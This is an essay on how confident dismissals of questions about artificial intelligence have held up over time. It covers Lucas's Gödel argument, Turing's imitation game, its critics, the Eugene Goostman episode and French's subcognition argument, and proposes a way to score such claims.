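# How confident dismissals of questions about artificial intelligence have held up

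## What counts as a confident dismissal, and how can one be scored?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as play chess, translate, prove theorems or hold a conversation. Since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing published a paper on whether machines can think, researchers and philosophers have repeatedly declared questions about AI meaningless, already answered or a waste of time. Enough has happened since then to compare many of those verdicts with events.

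Until the 1980s most AI researchers worked on what is now called symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules for a machine to follow. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, had words such as "red", "block" and "pick up" in its vocabulary, and rules for turning commands that used them into actions. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections as it processes data until it produces the right outputs, rather than by following rules that someone wrote. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Many of the older verdicts were about symbolic programs, and people often disagree about whether they also apply to neural networks.

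Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. This is hard to guarantee with a neural network because its behaviour is shaped by training, not by goals a programmer wrote down, and it may not behave as intended in situations that training did not cover. Some researchers think the consequences could be catastrophic. Others have dismissed the worry, and how earlier dismissals turned out is evidence of how much confidence theirs deserve.

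### Four kinds of dismissal

A confident dismissal is a statement that a question is meaningless, already settled, or not worth studying, made with little or no stated doubt. The lack of doubt matters. Someone who suspects that machines will never do a thing, and adds that they may be wrong, has only made a guess. Dismissals come in four kinds:

- *The question is meaningless.* Turing himself, in 1950, thought "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and offered a test in its place.
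- *The question is settled, and the answer is no.* The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, wrote that we could never, "not even in principle", have a mechanical model of the mind.
- *The question is settled, and the answer is yes.* John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs.
- *The question is not worth studying now.* In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

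Each kind of dismissal requires different evidence. One working machine can be enough to refute a "no", but no machine could refute McCarthy's "yes", because everyone agrees about how thermostats behave and the dispute is about the word "belief". Calling a question meaningless looks like a mistake if people later find a version of it on which they can make progress. "Not worth studying now" is a claim about timing, and it can be wrong even if the feared event never happens, as long as earlier work would have been useful.

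### Getting a checkable claim out of a philosophical one

Philosophers seldom state their verdicts in a testable form. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) propose a way to extract testable predictions from them. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims of impossibility, just as the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work. Where an argument contains no such statement, they look for one in the intuition behind it, though they accept that the philosopher may disown the result. They also warn against exaggerating an argument one dislikes until it is easy to refute, or narrowing one that one favours until it can't be falsified.

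A scoring procedure follows from this fairly directly:

1. Quote the verdict as its author first wrote it, with the date.
2. Separate the in-principle claim (no machine of a given kind could ever do or have something, however much it improves) from the performance claim (what a machine will or will not be able to do, which tests can check).
3. State what would count against each.
4. Mark each one upheld, refuted, mixed or undecided.

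A claim is "mixed" if it holds on one fair reading and fails on another, and "undecided" if the evidence does not yet settle it. Each mark also needs a date. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines had still not managed any of the tasks in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. The first task listed is using language. Their statement was defensible then, but language models have since made it out of date.

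Step 2 often leaves little on the performance side. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds's 2009 argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That still allows for a program that beats every human at everything a human will ever encounter. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) makes a claim of the same form, that language models cannot decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and that the difficulty is "not one of scale but principle". Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, but nobody has shown that people can, and the theorem leaves open which programs a given model will judge correctly.

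### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas's 1961 paper is the example on which Armstrong and colleagues demonstrate their method, and it repays a closer look than they had room for. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference; it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system S that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula G that amounts to "G has no proof in S":

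G ↔ ¬Prov_S(⌜G⌝)

Here ⌜G⌝ is a number that encodes G. Suppose S proved G. Then S would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to the statement that S does not prove G, G is true. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S also cannot prove Con(S), the standard formula for the consistency of S.

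Lucas then argues that a machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Written as rules and axioms, these define a formal system whose theorems correspond to whatever the machine can produce as true. The machine cannot produce that system's Gödel formula as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concludes that the machine is not a complete model of the mind. Adding the missing formula as an axiom gives the improved machine a new Gödel formula of its own, and even adding a rule that generates the whole infinite series of such formulas yields a system with one more. Turing had already objected that a triumph over one machine is not a triumph over all of them. Lucas replies that one failure per machine is enough, because he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better.

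The argument depends on the claim that a person "can see that it is true". Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if S is consistent, so to conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Lucas saw this, and answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since people treat their contradictions as mistakes to be corrected. Many philosophers found this answer too hasty. A standard rejoinder uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can affirm it without trouble, but that hardly shows that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the same journal, likened the argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" but declined to defend the view that minds are machines. Armstrong and colleagues identify the crux as an unstated assumption that a real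 program on a real computer is less like a person than like a logically omniscient formal system, which has every consequence of its axioms immediately available.

After his concessions, Lucas's argument rules out almost nothing a machine might do, even though *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a scheme for sorting objections to digital consciousness, places it among objections about inputs and outputs. Lucas granted that machines might do better than minds "in nearly all respects". Near the end he even allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might get the Gödel question right, but said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". Under that rule, no machine's success could count against him. Armstrong and colleagues therefore set the impossibility claim aside as untestable and draw a weaker claim from the intuition behind it: "Self-reference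 will be a problem with advanced AIs."

The in-principle claim itself remains undecided, and logicians are still arguing over it. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, attacks the idea that a formal system must be blind to its own consistency. The usual formula for the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, is a single statement about all x: no x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov objects that "all x" in PA takes in more than the ordinary numbers, including infinite "non-standard" ones that encode no real proof. He works instead with a series of statements, one for each ordinary number n, each to the effect that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. He then constructs a procedure s that produces a proof of any statement in the series, and one proof inside PA that s always succeeds:

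PA ⊢ ∀x [s(x) proves Consistent(x)]

Artemov's argument leaves Gödel's theorems intact. PA still cannot prove Con(PA), so Lucas can still point to a formula that the machine cannot produce. If Artemov is right, though, Lucas can no longer suggest that this formula bears on whether the machine can establish its own consistency. Artemov acknowledges that a trick procedure can meet the same formal condition without establishing anything, so someone has to judge informally that s is not such a trick. A follower of Lucas would say that the mind contributes exactly this judgement. Artemov answers that the traditional reading of Gödel's second theorem relies on a similar judgement, that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. Testing a machine will not settle this disagreement.

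### Scoring the weaker prediction

"Self-reference" can mean several things, and the score depends on which.

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on sentences that refer to themselves. Each of its 200 items gives the beginning of a sentence and two possible endings, only one of which makes the whole sentence true. For "The penultimate word in this sentence is", the right ending is "is" and the wrong one is "sentence". Most models performed close to chance, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the 60% range and untrained people scored between 89% and 93%. The models also did badly on control questions that mentioned other sentences and involved no self-reference, so their low scores don't clearly confirm the prediction. Most of them seem to have had trouble counting words and naming parts of speech, and only GPT-4 appeared to find self-reference itself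 harder. The models are also nearly three years old, so the scores don't show what current ones can do. *Speaking of Language* (2026) still lists the understanding of self-referential sentences as a research question.

Knowledge of one's own states is closer to what Lucas had in mind, since he expected machines to be "unable to reflect fully on their own performance and powers". *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies: they can predict their own behaviour from information that an outside observer lacks. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they do not have, and can misdescribe how they carry out a calculation. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It also cites experiments from the 1970s in which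 people confidently misidentified the causes of their own choices, so gaps in self-knowledge are not a good way to distinguish machines from minds.

Gödel's limit has been hard to notice in mathematics, where one might have expected it to matter. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives proofs of both Gödel theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People wrote the proofs, but a machine can evidently follow the reasoning that Lucas said any rational being could follow. Lucas also discussed a suggestion that a machine might adopt Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, as a provisional axiom. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's language model Claude completed a Lean version in 2026, in eleven days and some fourteen million lines. Fermat's theorem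 is not self-referential, so this does not change Gödel's limit, but it does suggest that the limit is far from most of the mathematics people care about.

The best evidence in the prediction's favour is a theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. They call it trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program that asks A about itself, loops forever if A answers "it stops", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate A can never answer "it stops", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops,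 and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A must decline to answer.

Self-reference does cause a problem here, of nearly the kind Lucas described, but the problem is narrow. The main theorem concerns systems that never err, and no current language model is error-free, although Panigrahy and Sharan derive a similar limit for systems whose stated probabilities are well calibrated. The human's advantage comes from being allowed to make an assumption about A, and requires no special insight. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

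The prediction deserves a score of "mixed". It holds if it means that advanced AI will have some difficulty with self-reference, which is provable for infallible systems. But Armstrong and colleagues describe the underlying intuition as the idea that self-reference will hinder building advanced AI, and events have gone against that version.

### What distorts a score

Knowing how a story ended makes the ending look obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it also leads people to misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues recommend setting later events aside and asking what a careful reader could have known at the time. They try this on the Dartmouth proposal, whose authors expected significant progress on language, abstraction or machine self-improvement from ten people in one summer. The organisers were among the best-qualified people alive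 and had broken the problem down sensibly, and by any reasonable measure, Armstrong and colleagues judge, theirs should have been the more reliable forecast than that of an outsider like the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965. It was not. So "refuted" is a mark for the claim, and whether its author was unreasonable is a separate matter. (Hindsight also affects which verdicts people collect in the first place, since famous blunders are easy to remember.)

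Authors also revise their earlier claims. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues still hold him to his 1965 text. The change can be slight. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect, Lucas (2003) says his 1961 paper was intended to show that minds are not Turing machines, Turing's idealised model of a computer. The 1961 paper opens with the broader thesis that minds "cannot be explained as machines". Its closing pages support the narrower reading, but a scorer should establish that from the paper rather than the retrospect.

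The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. People treated it as a mark of high intellect until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and then many decided that it only took fast search. Such a change of mind can be reasonable, because people did learn something about chess from seeing how Deep Blue played. Still, someone who had said that no computer would ever beat the champion had made a claim about chess, and Deep Blue's win proved it false, whatever chess requires. Lucas's escape clause is similar, but he redefines "machine" rather than "intelligence".

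All of these pressures are strongest when people mark their own work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-documented case, though he was forecasting advances and not dismissing them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in some detail. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and gave each assessor the list in a different random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of 18 people who volunteered, according to the online report *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine went through with it. They made 531 assessments:

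| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

That makes 42% true or weakly true. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the figures by only about a percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific.

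Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. It also shows how loosely he read his predictions. He had forecast that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes, and he marked this as right because some such systems existed and he had not said that they would be common. But he had written that translation software for phone calls would be "commonly used", and there he pointed to some new smartphone apps and conceded that one could quibble about the word.

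Scores from outsiders can also vary widely. *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports that a separate group of volunteers, whose work was neither blinded nor randomised, called only 30% of the statements true or weakly true. Dan Luu, working from a different list of Kurzweil's forecasts, arrived at 7%, against a claimed 86%. Part of that spread must come from how each scorer divided the text and how strictly they read words like "common", so scorers need to write down their standard before they start. Setting the terms in advance can also make self-scoring more honest. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them, as first written, every New Year's Day for 32 years.

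## Was "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss?

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens by proposing to consider the question "Can machines think?" Nine pages later, Turing writes that he believes the question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He then devotes most of the rest of the paper to answering people who believe machines cannot think.

Turing objected to the question's wording. He wrote that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" lay in how people commonly use them, the question would have to be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. So he replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit in another room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator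 will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the helper's part, so the machine has to pass for a human being. This is roughly the game that people now call the Turing test.

When Turing called the question too meaningless to discuss, he also made two forecasts. He predicted how well computers would play the imitation game in about fifty years, and he predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

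### Did Turing contradict himself?

It looks odd to call a question meaningless and then rebut nine arguments about it. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that there is no contradiction, because Turing never takes up the original question directly. On this reading he answers the objections through the game, which puts machines and people on an equal footing. The replies bear this out only in part:

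| Objection | Turing's reply | Does the reply use the game? |
|---|---|---|
| Only beings with souls think | God could give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine | No |
| Thinking machines would be too dreadful | This calls for consolation, not refutation | No |
| Gödel's theorem limits machines | Nobody has shown that people escape such limits | Yes |
| Machines have no feelings | By that standard nobody can know that other people think | Yes |
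| A machine will never be kind, fall in love, make mistakes and so on | People are generalising from the simple machines they have seen | Yes |
| Machines only do what we order them to | They often surprise their makers, and they could learn | No |
| The nervous system is continuous, and computers are not | The interrogator could not exploit the difference | Yes |
| No set of rules covers all human conduct | People may still obey laws of nature that they do not know | No |
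| People may have extrasensory perception | Put the players in a telepathy-proof room | Yes |

Turing makes some use of the imitation game in five of his nine replies to objections. In the other four, he argues about thinking machines in general. He explains that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem" because people will disagree about whether the game is a fair substitute for it. This is reasonably consistent with calling the original question meaningless, since one can think a question is badly put and still point out that the usual arguments for answering "no" are bad.

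If the question had no meaning at all, though, "no" would have none either, and Turing could have dismissed all nine objections in a sentence. He seems to have meant that the question was too vague to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* presents the game in this spirit, as a more precise question that is somehow related to the first. Turing also wrote "I believe", and added that conjectures do no harm as long as one keeps them apart from proved facts, so his is a mild case of confident dismissal. (He was much surer about telepathy, for which he called the statistical evidence "overwhelming". That has aged badly.)

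### The arguments in Manchester

Turing wrote the paper after months of argument with colleagues at the University of Manchester. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reconstructs the argument from letters, minutes and newspaper reports. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, the university's professor of neurosurgery, gave a lecture in London on "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in which he refused to equate any machine with a brain unless it had feelings. *The Times* reported the lecture, and Turing responded in the same newspaper that he would not rule out even sonnets by machines, though a sonnet by a machine would "be better appreciated by another machine".

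That October Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's professor of philosophy, convened a seminar on minds and computing machines, as *Manchester minds and MIT ones* recounts. Notes of the discussion survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, held that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine. The mathematician Max Newman thought that logic could not solve the problem and that people would have to experiment. He said the interesting question was whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper.

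According to Gonçalves, these arguments explain the odd design of the game. Until 1949, Turing's main example of machine intelligence was chess. Polanyi was unimpressed by chess because people can write down its rules, and Jefferson thought speech was what separated people from animals, so Turing moved to conversation. Jefferson had also imagined a mechanical tortoise in the company of a real one, which would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". The helper in Turing's game has the same role as the real tortoise, which is to expose the impostor.

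Replacing the question with a test of behaviour also suited the philosophy of the day. Logical positivists such as Rudolf Carnap held that a statement says something about the world only if some observation could count for or against it, and behaviourist psychologists wanted to describe minds only by what people do. On these views, a question about thinking is empty if no behaviour could settle it. Such views were influential enough that the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays, replying to Turing in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), felt he had to make a "confession of faith" that private mental events exist. Donald MacKay, in *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), concluded that an artificial organism could in principle meet any behavioural test of mentality. He inferred that people had been posing the problem badly, not that such an organism must have a mind. Gonçalves reports that McCarthy and Claude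 Shannon, another founder of AI, liked Turing's criterion because it avoided "metaphysical notions of consciousness", but saw that a machine might satisfy it by looking up its replies in a suitable dictionary.

Turing did not argue from any such doctrine in the paper, and he said he did not want to give the impression that there was "no mystery about consciousness".

### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He believed that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, and that it could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

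Turing quoted the passage at length and replied that it set a standard nobody can meet. If you can only be sure that a machine thinks by being the machine, the same applies to other people. This is solipsism, which people avoid by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing added that examiners already use something like his game in the viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would no longer call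 it an easy contrivance.

Mays saw that the charge of solipsism fails, because one can have indirect and uncertain knowledge of other people's minds without being a solipsist. He also took Jefferson to mean that a sonnet is evidence of thinking only if thoughts and feelings produced it, since the same words might have come from a bank of relays or from monkeys at typewriters. This seems right. People have more than conversation to go on with each other, since they have similar bodies and upbringings, which a computer does not share. But monkeys could not answer follow-up questions, which is why Turing wanted a viva. A long conversation rules out many of the simple explanations of a good sonnet, even if it cannot establish that anyone felt anything.

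Current language models can write sonnets and defend the wording, as Turing imagined a machine doing. Shakespeare's sonnet would be a poor choice for the examination today, because models have trained on so much commentary about it. Their ability does not refute Jefferson, who, as Mays noticed, was not just saying that machines would be unable to write poetry. He also claimed that no mechanism could feel, even in principle, and this is undecided because researchers do not agree on how to test a machine for feeling.

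### Can submarines swim?

Later writers turned Turing's complaint about words into a reason to drop the subject. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did so in half a sentence of a conference address, *The threats to computing science* (1984). He said Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question that "we now know" is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The address was about the pressures that drew computer scientists away from the discipline of programming, and Dijkstra gave no argument for the comparison. The linguist Noam Chomsky has made similar remarks, treating whether to say that machines think as a decision about how far to stretch a word rather than a question of fact.

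Mays had already argued from the meanings of words in 1952, though he did so to support the answer "no". The *Oxford English Dictionary* contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will", so "machines can think" was close to a contradiction. He called this "a puzzle of our own making", and proposed to keep "thinking" for people and to call any device that imitated them a "robot".

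The submarine comparison works because everybody agrees on how fast submarines go and what drives them. The only thing left to decide is whether to call it swimming, and little depends on the answer. For thinking machines to be a similar case, people would have to agree on what the machines can do and how they do it, and differ only over the word "thinking", but in 1984 nobody knew what computers would be able to do.

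A recent survey suggests that the disagreement is still not mainly verbal. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, obtained complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked which criteria matter for intelligence, which of them current systems lack, and whether those systems are intelligent:

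| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (making sense of new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning (logical inference) | 83% | 59% |

Only 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent. The researchers chose much the same criteria for intelligence whatever their field, occupation or career stage, but split almost evenly over whether the machines met them. Their disagreement was therefore largely about the machines rather than the word "intelligent", whereas a dispute over whether submarines swim is about the word. They may still have understood the criteria differently, because "reasoning" is vague, and Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain all respondents understood it the same way.

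Several things that people meant by "Can machines think?" have in this way become questions for experiments. Testers can check whether a system solves problems unlike those it trained on. To find out whether it has learned something parrot fashion, they can write test items on which a superficial shortcut gives the wrong answer, or trace which steps inside a network led to its output. Newman's question about the Gödel paper can be tested too, since a mathematician could judge such a paper without a definition of thinking. Other parts of the question are about the meaning of words, such as whether "thinking" should apply only to living things. Whether a machine feels anything fits neither group, because no choice of words would settle it and there is no accepted experiment that does so yet.

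Turing's verdict therefore scores "mixed". The question was too vague to settle, but people could make progress on versions of it, as he was the first to show. Dijkstra's verdict was stronger, because he offered no better question. In his favour, engineers built language models without deciding whether the models would think. But people who asked whether machines could think were partly asking whether they could learn or deal with something new, and that turned out to be highly relevant to computing. Dijkstra's verdict also scores "mixed", but is closer to "refuted" than Turing's.

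### The forecast about how people would talk

Turing's forecast about language had not come true by the date he set. According to Gonçalves, McCarthy was disappointed that Deep Blue's victory in 1997 owed more to computing power than to thinking. In *Computing Science*, an essay from the late 1990s, Dijkstra still called it a sign of professional immaturity to describe inanimate objects in human terms. He added that it was easy to infuriate computing scientists by saying so, which suggests that many of them did talk about machines that way, though they could expect at least Dijkstra to contradict them.

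A quarter of a century later, the wording has changed more than the opinions. Højer and colleagues note that OpenAI's ordinary product information now describes its o1 models as ones that "think before they answer". Yet about 71% of the researchers they surveyed denied that current systems are intelligent, and about 60% denied it even of future systems based on similar technology. Asked to pick intelligent entities from a list, more of them chose ants than language models, and fewer chose amoebas. Senior researchers were the most sceptical, with 77% disagreeing, while about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students agreed. Opinion may be moving Turing's way, or people may just become more sceptical with seniority.

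The survey is an imperfect test of the forecast. It used the word "intelligent" rather than "thinking", the respondents were mostly academics in Europe and North America who chose to take part, and the systems they had in mind were much weaker than today's. Turing's forecast was also about "general educated opinion", which may differ from the opinion of specialists. There is little direct evidence about the public. Højer and colleagues point out that large surveys have mostly covered the effects of AI, and that a 2025 Pew survey of American adults and experts had no question about how people define or use the term. A fair score for the forecast is "refuted" for 2000 and "mixed" for today, because people now speak freely of machines thinking but others still contradict them.

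Gonçalves reads this forecast as a restatement, in everyday language, of the one about the game. If so, the two should have come true together, but they have not. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in June that two language models had convinced people that they were human, but by then some experts had already decided that such a result would prove very little.

### The test itself as meaningless

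Many of those experts spoke in London on 2 October 2025, when the Royal Society and the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Over 175 people attended and more than 1,000 watched online, according to the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025). Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that the speakers agreed it was time to retire the test. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* says more bluntly that the test is "pretty meaningless, and always was".

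Their main reason was that people are easy to fool. The computer scientist Alan Kay recalled ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching key words to stock replies, yet some users believed it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Wendy Hall, who directs the Web Science Institute, thought Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said passing the test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations.

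By "meaningless", Turing meant that the question lacked a definite meaning, whereas the speakers meant that a test with a definite result shows little. Evidence can help settle the speakers' claim, but ELIZA is weaker evidence than they suggested, because its users were not comparing it with a hidden person and trying to work out which was the machine. Communications of the ACM itself says that ELIZA failed the Turing test. ELIZA showed that people readily see understanding in a program when they have no reason to check.

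The New World mentions in passing that the ethicist Shannon Vallor also called the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningless, but does not give her reasons, so there is little to assess. AGI usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The term is certainly loose, and Højer and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI had tied its definition to profits. But a loose term can be made testable, as Turing showed with "think". For AGI, one can list the tasks and see whether a machine does them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus evidently finds the term meaningful enough to use. In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, a post about his talk at the same meeting, he writes that "we aren't close to AGI", which would be neither true nor false if Vallor is right.

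Gonçalves published his defence of Turing that November, partly in response to the meeting. He shows that Turing knew how easily people see a mind in a machine. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that playing chess against a machine feels like playing against "something alive", and that whether we find behaviour intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind as on the object. Turing also didn't want trickery to win. In 1951 he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education to produce a structure chosen beforehand. Gonçalves concludes that programs like ELIZA were never valid players, and blames Weizenbaum for the idea that the test is about deceiving people.

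Gonçalves is less convincing when he treats the game as a thought experiment that nobody needs to carry out. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". This reads more naturally as a plan than as rhetoric, which is how Gonçalves takes it.

Gonçalves rejects the charge that passing the test teaches nothing, arguing that it has brought two discoveries. Models generalise markedly better once they pass certain thresholds of data and computing power, and a machine can master human language from patterns of use, without handwritten rules. Both matter, but they came from building language models and would stand even if nobody had ever run a Turing test. He makes a better point when he asks who, before this happened, would have said that learning and using language requires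 no intelligence. Jefferson would not have, because he thought Descartes should have placed the soul in speech.

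## What became of the claim that no computer could pass the Turing test?

Turing also expected that by about 2000 a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the human after five minutes of questions. He thought a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had more storage than that, but no program could play nearly so well in an open conversation.

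Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the 70% is part of Turing's forecast, not of the test. People often mistake it for the pass mark. Researchers now usually say that a machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a person, which means they are right about half the time when they have to choose between one machine and one human. A machine that interrogators correctly identified 65% of the time would fulfil Turing's forecast but still fail the test.

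### Contests and a false alarm

From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize, funded by the American businessman Hugh Loebner, went each year to the program that a panel of judges found most humanlike. Five of the ten judges took the first winner for a person. But the rules then limited each program to one topic, and the winner's programmer had chosen "whimsical conversation", which excused nonsensical answers. The organisers dropped the limit in 1995. Loebner also promised $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, but nobody ever won it.

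By then some AI researchers thought the test was the problem. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that passing it was not a sensible goal for AI, and that treating it as one was damaging the field. They objected that the result depends on fallible judges, and that experimenters have to show that two things do not differ, which experiments are bad at showing. We can't check how the field would have developed without that goal, but later events support their view that it was not a sensible one. Companies trained language models to predict text and follow instructions, and the models' ability to pass for a person was a by-product.

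In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had become the first computer to pass the Turing test, at an event at the Royal Society. After five-minute conversations, it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, turning Turing's forecast into a criterion. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa writing in his second language, which gave judges a reason to forgive strange answers. Within days several computer scientists had dismissed the announcement. One of them, Scott Aaronson, asked the program how many legs a camel has, and it answered between two and four.

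Their confident dismissal has held up. Goostman failed to convince two thirds of the judges, and researchers who study the test do not count its result as a pass. The program arguably fulfilled Turing's forecast, fourteen years late, but that mainly shows how little the forecast required.

### French's argument

The most careful case that machines would fail came from a psychologist. Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that any machine able to pass would be intelligent. He denied that one would pass in the foreseeable future. His argument goes roughly as follows:

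1. Over a lifetime, people build up a network of associations between concepts, most of it unconscious.
2. The network depends on their bodies and their culture. Someone with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, cycling and long trousers.
3. These associations affect how people answer quite ordinary typed questions.
4. People from the same culture tend to answer alike, so an interrogator can find out the typical answers by asking around.
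5. Nobody could program all the associations into a computer. Virtually the only way to acquire them is to experience the world as people do.
6. An interrogator who asks enough of these questions will therefore unmask any machine that has not lived a human life.

French called the questions "subcognitive" because they reveal mental processes below the level of conscious thought. He accepted that someone might in theory build a machine that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries, but assumed that no computer would have such experiences any time soon.

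In French's version of the test, the interrogator first polls a sample of people from the same culture as the human player. She then puts the same questions to both players, compares their answers with the poll averages, and judges the player whose answers are closer to be the human.

One of the interrogator's questions is a small experiment. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". She times a sample of people on a list of such pairs, then gives the list to the two players. To match the sample's times, a machine would have to know how strongly the first word in each pair calls up the second in a typical human mind.

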